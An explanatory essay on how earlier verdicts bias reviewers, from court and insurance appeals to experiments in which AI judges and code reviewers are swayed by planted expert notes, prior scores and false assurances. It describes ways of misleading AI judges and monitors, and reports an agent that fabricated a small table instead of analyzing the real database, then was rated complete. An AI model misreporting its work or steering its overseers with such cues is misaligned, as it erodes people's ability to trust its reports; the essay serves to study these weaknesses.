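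Some reviewers choose which cases they review. The US Supreme Court takes a case only if four justices vote to hear it. According to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*, the Court reversed 47 decisions and affirmed 16 in its 2024–25 term, a reversal rate of 74.6 percent. Selection could explain this rate even if the justices are as deferential by temperament as other appeal judges, because they have little reason to hear a routine case that they think the lower court got right.

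### Denied treatments and disputed posts

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the US government's own health insurance for older people. Doctors must get the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for approval, or 7.7 percent, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those.

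The 81 percent success rate on appeal can't be applied to all denials, because successful appeals amount to only about 9 percent of denials and nobody knows how many of the unappealed ones would have been overturned. The error rate would be about 9 percent if patients appealed every bad denial and the insurers corrected them all, but about 81 percent if the appealed denials were typical.

The appeal reviewer may also have had better evidence. KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment, in which case the denial and its reversal could both have been reasonable. Because an appeal added the earlier denial and often new facts to the case, the figures are much less like an experiment with fixed evidence.

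The selection of stronger cases for appeal doesn't easily explain the differences between insurers. Kaiser reversed 51 percent of appealed denials, the lowest rate of any insurer KFF compared, even though its members appealed only 1.6 percent of denials and might be expected to have chosen unusually strong cases. Centene reversed 95.5 percent. Kaiser may receive different requests from other insurers because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group.

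KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in 2025. The rate was 47 percent in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. The 67 percent covers only non-urgent requests at six insurers, so it isn't evidence that the Medicare Advantage rate has fallen since 2024.

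When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers look at their denials more carefully. If so, the reviewer of a first appeal may defer less to a colleague when an outsider will check the result. But the markets also differ in many other ways, including their patients and the services that need approval.

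The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users contest decisions by social media platforms. In the law's first two years, platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, whose rulings aren't binding. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 59 percent of the decisions it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

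That 59 percent covers only the 2,907 cases in which the Centre could see the disputed content. In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply it and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Including these would raise the reversal rate to 88 percent, but a default ruling doesn't show whether the platform was right. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the Centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but could review fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35 percent of the disputes it reviewed.

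A second dispute body, User Rights, has a similar gap. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in showing that outside review is valuable.

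Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52 percent of the removals it reviewed and 63 percent of the decisions to leave reported content up. We would expect high rates for both because people appeal only the decisions they disagree with. The rates therefore can't show whether the platforms are too strict or too lenient overall.

The settings differ in who chooses the cases and what the reviewer sees:

| Reviewer | Share reversed | Who or what selects the cases |
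|---|---|---|
| Federal appeal courts, year to September 2025 | 7.9% | Losing parties |
| Supreme Court, 2024–25 term | 74.6% | The justices, from losers' requests |
| Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 80.7% | Patients and doctors, often with new documents |
| Platforms' own appeals, first two years of the EU law | 30% | Users |
| Appeals Centre Europe, to March 2026 | 59% | Users, where the Centre could see the content |

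To learn how often its first decisions are wrong, an institution could have new reviewers decide a random sample of cases, including ones nobody appealed, without seeing the original verdicts. To measure how much reviewers defer to those verdicts, it could give a second group the same cases with the verdicts attached.

### The no-deference rule for employer health plans

Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and a federal regulation, *Claims procedure* (eCFR, 29 CFR 2560.503-1), sets rules for how these plans handle appeals. When a patient appeals a denied claim, the plan must review the claim without deferring to the denial. The reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. If the denial depended on a medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional who wasn't consulted the first time and isn't a subordinate of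 anyone who was. The reviewer must also consider new material from the patient.

A new reviewer has no earlier decision of their own to defend. Excluding subordinates reduces the pressure to agree with a superior, which may have affected the auditors in Wilks's experiments. Under the ban on deference, the reviewer must decide whether the plan should pay, rather than whether the denial was reasonable.

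However, the regulation doesn't require blind review. The new reviewer may read the denial and its reasons before the medical file, and may be influenced by the denial even when told to give it no weight. Legal professionals in the German sentencing experiments shifted their sentences toward numbers they knew were random. Hiding the denial throughout an appeal would also be hard, since the patient's letter will usually argue against it.

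In an internal appeal, the plan reviews its refusal to pay afresh, but if the patient loses and sues, the court often defers to the plan's decision. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that judges should defer if the plan's terms give its administrator discretion over who is eligible for benefits.

A plan can lose this advantage by ignoring the regulation. In a case against Yale Health Plan, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described a denial notice whose only explanation was "SERVICE NOT AUTHORIZED". It held that if a plan breaks the rules on claims, a court will generally review its denial afresh, unless the lapse was inadvertent and harmless. By the same reasoning, an appeal reviewer would have little reason to defer to a ruling on the backup deletion that consisted only of the words "violation confirmed".

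## AI judges shown an earlier verdict

An AI judge can often test an agent's work directly. For example, if the agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database, a judge with access to the database can count them. Brown and colleagues tested whether judges with this kind of access are still swayed by someone else's opinion. They told the judges that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict.

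The judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two language models with publicly available weights, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge read an agent's full transcript and decided whether the agent had completed its task. The roughly 980 cases came from five datasets, covering databases, file organization, web research, command-line tasks and repairs to real software.

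The judge's verdict was the majority of three runs, both with and without the expert's note. The note, which gave no reasons, appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. If the judge had passed the work, the note said a domain expert had "determined with confidence" that the agent left some requirements unmet. If the judge had failed it, the note said the expert had found that the agent met them all.

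### Right verdicts overturned

The table shows the harmful flip rate, the share of a judge's right verdicts that the note turned wrong.

| Type of task | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| File organization | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Web research | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Command line | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software repairs | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
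| All cases | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

Brown and colleagues summarize the effect as "up to 40%" of correct verdicts, which fits Opus's overall rate. Qwen's 77 percent is higher but comes from only 47 verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without a note, at 76 percent. If notes appeared only where they contradicted a correct verdict, its accuracy would fall to 47 percent, the lowest of the four, while Sonnet's would fall only from 75 to 67 percent. Sonnet had done the command-line and software tasks itself, so it may have kept its verdicts on them because it favored its own work.

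Some verdicts would have changed by chance even without a note. The table includes these changes because Brown and colleagues compared the new verdicts with the original ones, not with a second set reached without a note. Chance would on average produce as many helpful flips as harmful ones, so it can't explain Opus's 150 helpful and 287 harmful flips. But Sonnet had 81 helpful and 78 harmful flips, so their total is weak evidence that the note had an effect, although Sonnet often cited the expert when it changed its verdict.

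A much weaker note also seemed to sway the judges. It came from someone who "only skimmed this quickly" and thought the agent might not have finished the task. Averaged over every combination of judge and dataset, judges reversed 11 percent of correct verdicts after seeing this note, compared with 31 percent after seeing the expert's. Random changes in verdicts could account for a good part of the 11 percent.

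On four of the five datasets, notes claiming failure misled the AI judges more often than notes claiming success. In web research, judges reversed 53 percent of their correct pass verdicts after a note claiming failure and 14 percent of their correct fail verdicts after a note claiming success. The rates were 61 and 34 percent for databases, 50 and 18 percent for file organization, and 28 and 5 percent for command-line tasks. For software repairs they were 21 and 36 percent, so which kind of note misleads judges more probably depends on the task.

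### Wording, source and position

Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet a more detailed task to find out which features of a note matter. Sonnet read transcripts of failed runs and marked which types of error the agent had made, from a list of seven or nine. They then showed it a note that attributed every type on the list to the agent. The table shows the percentage of initially unmarked types that Sonnet marked after seeing the note, so 100 percent would mean it accepted the whole accusation.

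| Feature varied | Version of the note | Unmarked types now marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States that the errors are present | 65% |
| | Tells the judge to treat them as present | 46% |
| | Asks the judge to check for them | 22–24% |
| Source | Domain expert | 80% |
| | Reviewer | 69% |
| | No source | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier AI judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
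| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Appearing to" | 35% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |
| Position | System prompt | 77% |
| | User's message after the transcript | 66% |
| | One of the assistant's turns | 43% |

Telling Sonnet that the errors were present had two to three times the effect of asking it to check for them. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo note of the same length. Repeating the accusation in 25 places in the transcript had no more effect than making it once at the end.

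These figures measure how far Sonnet's answers moved, but not how many became wrong, because nobody had independently established which errors the agents had made. Every run had failed, so some of the accusations were surely true. Sonnet also gave more weight to confident claims and to experts, as a sensible reader would. But a real expert would hardly ever accuse one agent of every error on a list, so a careful judge might have been suspicious.

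The results for sources are relevant to the backup deletion, where an AI filter reviews the case before the human does. If an AI judge replaced the human reviewer, "an earlier AI judge found a likely violation" might sway it only about half as much as the same claim from an expert. The comparison is imperfect because the notes were worded differently. The note about the AI judge said it had "identified" the errors, while the other notes said that someone had "pre-tagged" them.

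*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) provides stronger evidence about the effect of an answer's source. Four other models were given yes-or-no questions, with a prompt saying that a group of experts, friends or language models had all given a certain answer, which was right half the time. When the prompt attributed a wrong answer to nine experts, the models gave that answer to 37 percent of reading questions, compared with 16 percent when it was attributed to nine language models. On moral questions the figures were 64 and 39 percent. Friends had about as much influence as language models.

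The models would have given some of these wrong answers anyway, but that doesn't explain the gap between experts and other sources. When one expert and one language model disagreed on a reading question and the tested model changed its original answer, it switched to the expert's answer 91 percent of the time. Whether advice came from a human or a machine mattered far less to people in the teacher and aircraft experiments.

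### Checking the work and deferring anyway

Brown and colleagues also studied how the judges came to change their verdicts. A panel of three language models, given the correct outcome, compared each changed run with the same judge's run without a note and classified the change as one of three types.

In the type called over-trust, the judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then gives the expert's verdict instead. One judge confirmed that an agent had added all 200 customer records to a database, and it checked several against the source. The judge wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success but failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

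The judge may instead make up a reason to change its verdict. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size. It then speculated that the agent had worked in the wrong folder, even though its own check showed that the agent had used the folder under review.

Under-investigation means the judge stops investigating once it finds something that fits the note. One agent had to analyze a company database with about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 employees and analyzed that instead. Without a note, the judge counted the records in the real database, discovered the deception and rated the work 25 percent complete. With a note saying an expert had found the work complete, the judge stopped at the made-up table and rated the work 95 percent complete.

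Over-trust accounted for 75 percent of Opus's harmful flips and 67 percent of Sonnet's. The two open-weight models more often fabricated reasons or stopped early. These percentages include ratings of qualities such as robustness, which had no independent right answer. Brown and colleagues call the Opus model 4.7 in their methods and settings but 4.6 in two passages about these failures, probably by mistake.

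To check the panel's work, three people classified 97 harmful flips without seeing its answers. By majority, they attributed 73 percent to over-trust, 18 percent to under-investigation and 9 percent to fabrication. The panel agreed with them in 74 percent of cases, but it found fabrication 26 times, compared with their 9. Over-trust may therefore be even more common than the panel found.

"Over-trust" implies that deferring was a mistake, which isn't obvious from the judge's point of view. Opus was wrong about a quarter of the time without a note. If a confident expert is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the expert will be right in about 74 percent of their disagreements. A judge that believed the note would therefore often be right to defer. But that figure is an average, and a judge that has just counted all 200 records has much better evidence than usual.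 Before deferring, it would need the expert to explain what was wrong with the records.

The two Claude models also changed more correct verdicts in longer runs. Brown and colleagues conclude that the note most affects the judges that investigate hardest, and that telling a judge to look harder won't help. However, they didn't control how long a judge investigated. Difficult cases probably take more steps and leave the judge less certain, and a judge that finds evidence contradicting the expert may keep looking. Either would produce the same pattern, even if extra investigation made judges more resistant to the note. The open-weight models changed fewer correct verdicts in longer runs.

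### Earlier scores left in the prompt

A judge may also see an earlier verdict as a line of metadata that doesn't come from an expert. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. They got 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 scoring attempts. The table shows how much the scores changed when the prompt included a made-up history of a failed earlier attempt.

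| Model | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in score was entirely below zero, though only barely for two. The effect on the eighth, Llama 3.1 8B, was indistinguishable from zero, and its apparent rise in acceptance could be due to chance. Larger models were not consistently more or less resistant. The effect averaged about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but only 0.05 for code reviews. The thousands of repetitions make the results precise for these 20 texts, but provide little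 evidence about how scores for other texts would change.

A judge that believed the history had some reason to lower its score, though a revision might have fixed the earlier version's faults. But if the judge treated the previous score as evidence, a 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave almost the same score in both cases. It gave the piece 5.0 with no history, 4.8 when told it was a revision, and about 4.4 when also shown an attempt number and a failing score, however low. On a summarization task, however, each extra point in the previous score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27. The experiment didn't include passing scores, so it can't show whether a good history would have raised scores.

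Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. A small classifier had sorted the cases into three categories, and people had determined the right answers. GPT-4.1 reviewed the cases with and without the classifier's label. Of the 222 that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 48 without the label and 25 with it. Showing the label reduced corrections by 48 percent, though GPT-4.1 made few even without it.

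The classifier had labeled the other 219 cases correctly. For these, the researchers replaced its label with a wrong one chosen at random. GPT-4.1 had been right about 167 of them when shown no label, and it switched to the false label in 17 of those, or 10.18 percent.

Both tests used only wrong labels, but the classifier's real labels were right about half the time, in 219 of the 441 cases. GPT-4.1 did no better without labels, getting 215 right, or 49 percent. It was right in 48 cases that the classifier got wrong, and wrong in 52 that the classifier got right. In ordinary use, seeing the label would have led GPT-4.1 to get some of those 48 wrong but might have helped it get some of the 52 right. The loss of corrections therefore doesn't show that hiding the label would make the system more accurate overall.

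Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, studied an AI judge in a system for detecting illicit cryptocurrency transactions. The judge sees a risk score from an earlier stage, similar to one a monitor might produce. The researchers wrote 28 cases that clearly did or didn't break the rules, and attached a score of 0.10 or 0.90. When the score contradicted the facts, Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that the system normally used, followed the score in 96 percent of its verdicts. The larger Llama 3.1 70B did so in 16 percent.

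Some of this happened because the system's prompt told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level. When the prompt instead called the score an uncertain estimate, the small model's verdict still depended on the score about half the time, but the score changed at most 10 percent of the other three models' verdicts. Under the original prompt, all four models followed the score every time when judging real Bitcoin transactions described only by anonymous numbers. Chaughule and colleagues accept that this can be rational, since the earlier stage was fairly accurate and the judges couldn't interpret the numbers.

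The score still influenced the judge after it was removed from the prompt, because another AI agent had seen it before gathering the evidence. Details such as how many wallets that agent had looked up revealed whether the score was high or low. The observers in the mock interrogation experiment were influenced indirectly in the same way.

### When the earlier verdict is right

In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) tested whether language models benefit from seeing a correct score. They asked the models to rate 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, as specialist reviewers had already done. In one condition, they included the specialists' rounded average in the prompt but attributed it to another AI model. They instructed the reviewing model to depart from this score only if the paper contained substantial evidence for doing so.

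Showing the models the correct score made their ratings more accurate in all seven combinations of model and prompt. Llama 3.1 405B improved from 64 to 84 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B improved from 49 to 55 percent with one prompt and from 57 to 77 percent with another. In a separate test with the first of those prompts, the researchers gave the 8B model each possible score in turn, and its final rating matched the supplied score 32 percent of the time. This is barely more than the 25 percent expected from a model that ignored the score, because one of the four scores would always equal its own rating.

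It also made new mistakes when the score was correct. In one setting, it corrected 21 of its 41 wrong ratings but changed 21 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy didn't improve. A correct score gave it no reason to abandon right ratings, so unstable answers or the longer prompt probably caused these errors.

The correct score also influenced the written reviews. When it led Llama 3.1 8B, the main model analyzed, to raise a rating that had been too low, the new review typically contained more praise and less criticism. A later reader could easily take the review's reasons as independent support for the score.

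The 84 percent accuracy is also less impressive because the supplied score was always right by the experiment's own standard. The experiment shows that models can benefit from good information, but not that their reviews improve on that information.

The notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment were true whenever the judge's original verdict was wrong, so the data also show how context can help. After seeing the note, Opus corrected 65 percent of its wrong verdicts, Qwen 46 percent, GPT-OSS 42 percent and Sonnet 33 percent. Every judge changed its wrong verdicts more often than its right ones. The evidence may have helped the judges recognize when the expert was right, or they may already have been less sure of their wrong verdicts.

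In about a third of the corrections, the judge made a useful new check. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the website blocked the judge from opening the list. Without an earlier verdict to read, the judge assumed the claim was true. After reading that an expert had judged the work incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't there. In another 29 percent of corrections, the judge simply adopted the expert's verdict. In the rest, it reconsidered evidence it already had.

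These notes always contradicted the judge, but the results allow a rough estimate of how more reliable notes would affect its accuracy. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time, whether or not Opus is right, and Opus always keeps its verdict when the expert agrees. If Opus responds to disagreement as it did in the experiment, the expert's notes would raise its accuracy from 76 to 87 percent. If the expert were right only half the time, Opus's accuracy would fall to 69 percent. The notes would help if the expert were right more than about two-thirds of the time.

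Even then, Opus's 87 percent is below the expert's 90, so a human reviewer who also sees the expert's note would probably learn more from a verdict Opus reached without seeing the note.

A judge that ignored every note would have harmful flips only by chance, but it would also lose the benefit of good advice. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only to resist misleading signals made them more accurate when a signal was misleading, but less accurate when it was correct or when there was none. The warnings and other simple remedies that Brown and colleagues tried also suppressed helpful flips.

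Their notes were also unusual because they stated a verdict firmly and gave the judge nothing to check. A colleague's note on the backup deletion would more likely make a claim the judge could look up, such as that the agent never asked permission or that company policy protects those files. False claims of this kind might do less harm than an unsupported verdict because the judge can check them, or more harm if they make the note sound better informed.

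The newest models may also be harder to sway. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide borderline requests, such as refunds and warranty claims, after reading three very similar past cases. Changing the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers detected no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. But the past decisions were about other people's requests. A model could sensibly disregard those and still defer to an expert who had reviewed the same case.

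## AI reviewers given alarms, assurances and accounts of checking

A note that turns an AI judge against good work may have made the judge worse at telling good work from bad, or only more willing to condemn. Security review of software can show which, because it gives both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. When programmers fix a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit), they leave two nearly identical versions of the same function, a self-contained piece of a program. A good reviewer should condemn the old version and clear the repaired one, whatever anyone has said about them.

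### The same code with a different introduction

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 435 such pairs from PrimeVul, a public collection, and changed only the text that introduced the code. Some versions described the code's author as a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others reported that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable, and still others changed the description of the task or its consequences. The models also reviewed about 2,200 vulnerable Java and Python functions without repaired counterparts.

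A model's susceptibility to a cue was the gap between the shares of vulnerabilities it caught under the reassuring and alarming versions, divided by the share it caught with a neutral introduction. Susceptibility averaged 33.2 percent for the framing of the task, 23.5 percent for the earlier scan and 18.4 percent for the author's reputation. A model that catches half the vulnerabilities with a neutral introduction and has a susceptibility of 33 percent would therefore show a gap of about 17 percentage points. The averages ignore the direction of the gap, and some models moved in the opposite direction to the cue. GPT-5.2 caught 90 percent of the vulnerabilities in the PrimeVul pairs with a neutral introduction, but 81 percent when told that a scan had marked the code vulnerable.

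False-alarm rates rose and fell with hit rates. Across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, each additional point of difference in hit rates came with about 0.99 points of difference in false-alarm rates. The table shows two of the models, with d' (sensitivity) and c (the criterion) calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Earlier scan | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
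| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Safe" | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.16 |
| | Not mentioned | 73% | 63% | 0.27 | −0.48 |
| | "Vulnerable" | 89% | 84% | 0.26 | −1.11 |
| Llama 3.3 | "Safe" | 28% | 23% | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| | Not mentioned | 52% | 49% | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| | "Vulnerable" | 69% | 68% | 0.05 | −0.48 |

The scan's verdict shifted Claude's threshold for calling a function vulnerable by almost a full standard deviation but did not change its sensitivity. That sensitivity was already very low, and Llama was close to guessing. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the eight models at telling the versions apart, called 92 percent of the vulnerable functions vulnerable, but also about 80 percent of the repaired ones. The models therefore had little ability that a misleading cue could reduce. The experiment is fairly good evidence that an alarming introduction doesn't create skill, but much weaker evidence that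 a reassuring one leaves skill intact.

Shahriar and colleagues also point out that precision, the share of flagged functions that were in fact vulnerable, stayed near 50 percent. This adds little, because half the functions were vulnerable, so any reviewer that can barely tell the versions apart will have a precision near 50 percent however readily it flags functions. The models may have performed poorly partly because they had to answer immediately and explain themselves in ten words or fewer.

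Some of the extra hits were also right for the wrong reason, though a hit rate still counts them as successes. GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions when they were attributed to a principal engineer, but cleared them when they were attributed to a junior developer or had a neutral introduction. It identified the real flaw in only two, was partly right about two more and clearly wrong about five. In one of those five, it reported a memory error that didn't exist and missed a failed check that could crash the program.

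A reliable flag justifies condemning code on less evidence, even though this causes some extra false alarms. The researchers therefore set too strict a standard when they argue that a model making sensible use of an alarming cue would read the code more closely, which shouldn't increase false alarms. The cue was worthless here because the researchers attached it equally to vulnerable and repaired functions, but the models had no way of knowing that.

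The cues had more effect where the evidence was less obvious, as in the experiments on fingerprint examiners. The earlier scan changed detection by an average of 16.8 points for types of flaw that require following a program's state, such as division by zero, and by 10.5 points for types with a recognizable pattern.

### Notes about particular lines of code

A scan that reports only "safe" or "vulnerable" gives a reviewer no specific claim to check against the code. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested more specific claims. Liu and Gao wrote a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it, and gave its notes to AI reviewers. The analyzer might report that a function checks a number before using it to access memory, or that no such check exists.

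The researchers then falsified some of the notes. For a vulnerable function, the reviewer received a false assurance that the missing check was present, with a particular line cited as evidence. For a repaired function, the reviewer received a false alarm that a check was missing when it was there. A reviewer could refute either claim by reading the function. The full study used 916 pairs from PrimeVul, eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, though the main comparisons used only 83 vulnerable and 67 repaired functions.

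True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points in the two configurations that saw all of them, a difference that could easily be chance. False assurances made a model called DeepSeek-chat less accurate on vulnerable functions. It condemned 64 percent of them, compared with 75 percent when it had true notes about the same operations. False alarms made it more accurate on repaired functions, of which it condemned 21 percent, compared with 33 percent.

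False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. False assurances cut detection by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven models that Liu and Gao tested later. The 19-point losses come from the two worst-affected models, so they don't represent the typical effect. When the researchers pooled all the functions each model had reviewed, the loss was 8 points for both DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-plus.

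Replacing the true notes on a vulnerable function removes a correct warning about the missing check as well as adding a false assurance, so the false assurance may not account for all of that loss. True notes about the relevant operations had raised DeepSeek-chat's detection by about 6 points over no notes, although that gain was within the range of chance. Removing the warning may therefore explain as much as half of the model's 11-point loss.

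The models' written answers suggest why false alarms and false assurances had such different effects. DeepSeek-chat disputed the notes in 80 percent of its answers after false alarms and 28 percent after false assurances. After an alarm, it typically went to the line in question, found the check and dismissed the warning. After an assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. Qwen-plus was an exception, disputing false assurances slightly more often than false alarms.

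Liu and Gao tested whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms by asking DeepSeek-chat, in a separate step, to check every claim against the code. It refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms, so it could usually recognize a false assurance when asked to check. This separate check was one step of a remedy they also tested.

The same test casts some doubt on how carefully the model examined alarms. It rejected only 2 percent of true assurances but 45 percent of true alarms. Its sensitivity in telling true claims from false ones (d') was about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for alarms. Some of its apparent care in checking alarms during the audits may therefore have been a general tendency to dismiss them, which gives the right answer when every alarm is false.

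### Measuring deference in each direction

Accuracy can hide deference in a model that condemns nearly everything, because a false alarm has few innocent functions left to turn against. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far false notes moved verdicts toward whatever the notes claimed, compared with true notes about the same operations:

assurance shift = share of vulnerable functions cleared with false assurances − share cleared with true notes

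alarm shift = share of repaired functions condemned with false alarms − share condemned with true notes

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose false assurances raise the share of vulnerable functions a model calls safe from 20 to 31 percent, while false alarms lower the share of repaired functions it calls vulnerable from 40 to 35 percent. The assurance shift is +0.11 and the alarm shift is −0.05, so the asymmetry is 0.11 − (−0.05) = +0.16. A model that followed both kinds of note equally would have an asymmetry of zero.

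The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four configurations, where the asymmetry averaged +0.13. They then fixed a hypothesis and an analysis before testing seven new models. They published the record of this plan only after collecting the data, so outsiders have to trust the dates. In the new models, the asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six of the seven. The seventh, Kimi K2.6, condemned 79 percent of functions even with true notes, and neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much.

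These results show that context can make a reviewer worse at detection. If DeepSeek-chat received false assurances about vulnerable functions and true notes about repaired ones, its d' would fall from about 1.1 to 0.8. Shahriar and colleagues gave both versions of a function the same introduction, so hits and false alarms moved together. An analyzer with a blind spot, by contrast, gives wrong assurances where the flaws are. In the backup case, a monitor would weaken detection in this way if it wrongly reported "the agent confirmed the deletion with the engineer" only when agents had failed to ask.

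### An agent's account of its own checking

Assurances can also come from the agent under review. Agents often describe the steps they took and say that they verified the result. Chen and colleagues found that confident accounts of this kind made AI reviewers less likely to approve bad work.

Five models reviewed an assistant's recommendations for 19 requests, such as one for the best French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and a reasonable price. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke one. When it broke one, the reviewers could always see a customer review that revealed the problem. The assistant either gave no account of its work or gave one of three: a four-step summary, a walkthrough of every requirement, or a walkthrough with a claim to have rechecked one requirement. In half the trials, labels showed which restaurant each customer review described.

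The table shows how often the reviewers rejected correct recommendations, first with no account and then with the longest one.

| AI reviewer | Customer reviews unlabeled | Customer reviews labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No clear change |

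The Claude models' increases of 8 and 11 points aren't trivial, but each percentage comes from only about 57 judgments, and neither trend was statistically distinguishable from zero. Both models come from the same developer, so the experiment can't show what made them steadier.

The reviewers caught at least 99 percent of the bad recommendations whatever account they saw. With unlabeled reviews, their pooled sensitivity (d') rose from 2.42 with no account to 2.68 with the longest, while their criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts shifted the reviewers' criterion but did not change their competence.

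The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The reviewers missed about four of 285 bad recommendations when they had no account and none when they had the longest. If they had also caught those four, their calculated d' would have fallen from about 3.2 to 2.7. When hit rates are this close to perfect, a few verdicts can determine whether sensitivity appears to hold or drop. The rise in wrongful rejections is well supported, but the errors were too easy to catch for us to tell whether a persuasive account would hide a subtle one.

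The reviewers' stated reasons help explain why an account written to support a recommendation would count against it. When the customer reviews were unlabeled, reviewers in about 60 percent of wrongful rejections cited the difficulty of telling which restaurant a review described. This fair complaint disappeared once the reviews had labels. In about half of the remaining wrongful rejections, reviewers treated a requirement as failed because no customer review confirmed it. A longer account makes more claims, so a reviewer who expects each one to be confirmed has more to find unproven.

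Qwen3-Next-80B, the worst-affected model, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence was almost no help in spotting these mistakes. Gemma's confidence was almost 16 points lower when it was wrong, which could be of some use to a later reviewer.

### Smaller changes in sensitivity are harder to detect

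Context has also shifted the criterion in other experiments on AI reviewers. Laubrock's study examined judgments of whether people or machines had written German texts. In the 14 comparisons where the answers were not nearly all the same, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d' did so in only three.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open-weight models check mathematical solutions. Before some of the checks, the model's context included a finished exchange in which it had audited and repaired a different solution. In all 15 combinations of model and wording, false alarms were 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than in checks that followed an unrelated exchange of similar length. The criterion, which is the threshold for flagging an error, also moved toward leniency in all 15 compared with checks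 with no earlier exchange. Thirteen of those shifts remained significant after correction for multiple tests, but no change in d', which measures how well the models distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, did.

The leniency was useful here because the models had been condemning too readily. One of the researchers examined 50 of a model's false alarms by hand and found that 41 were simply wrong. The models missed only slightly more real errors after becoming more lenient.

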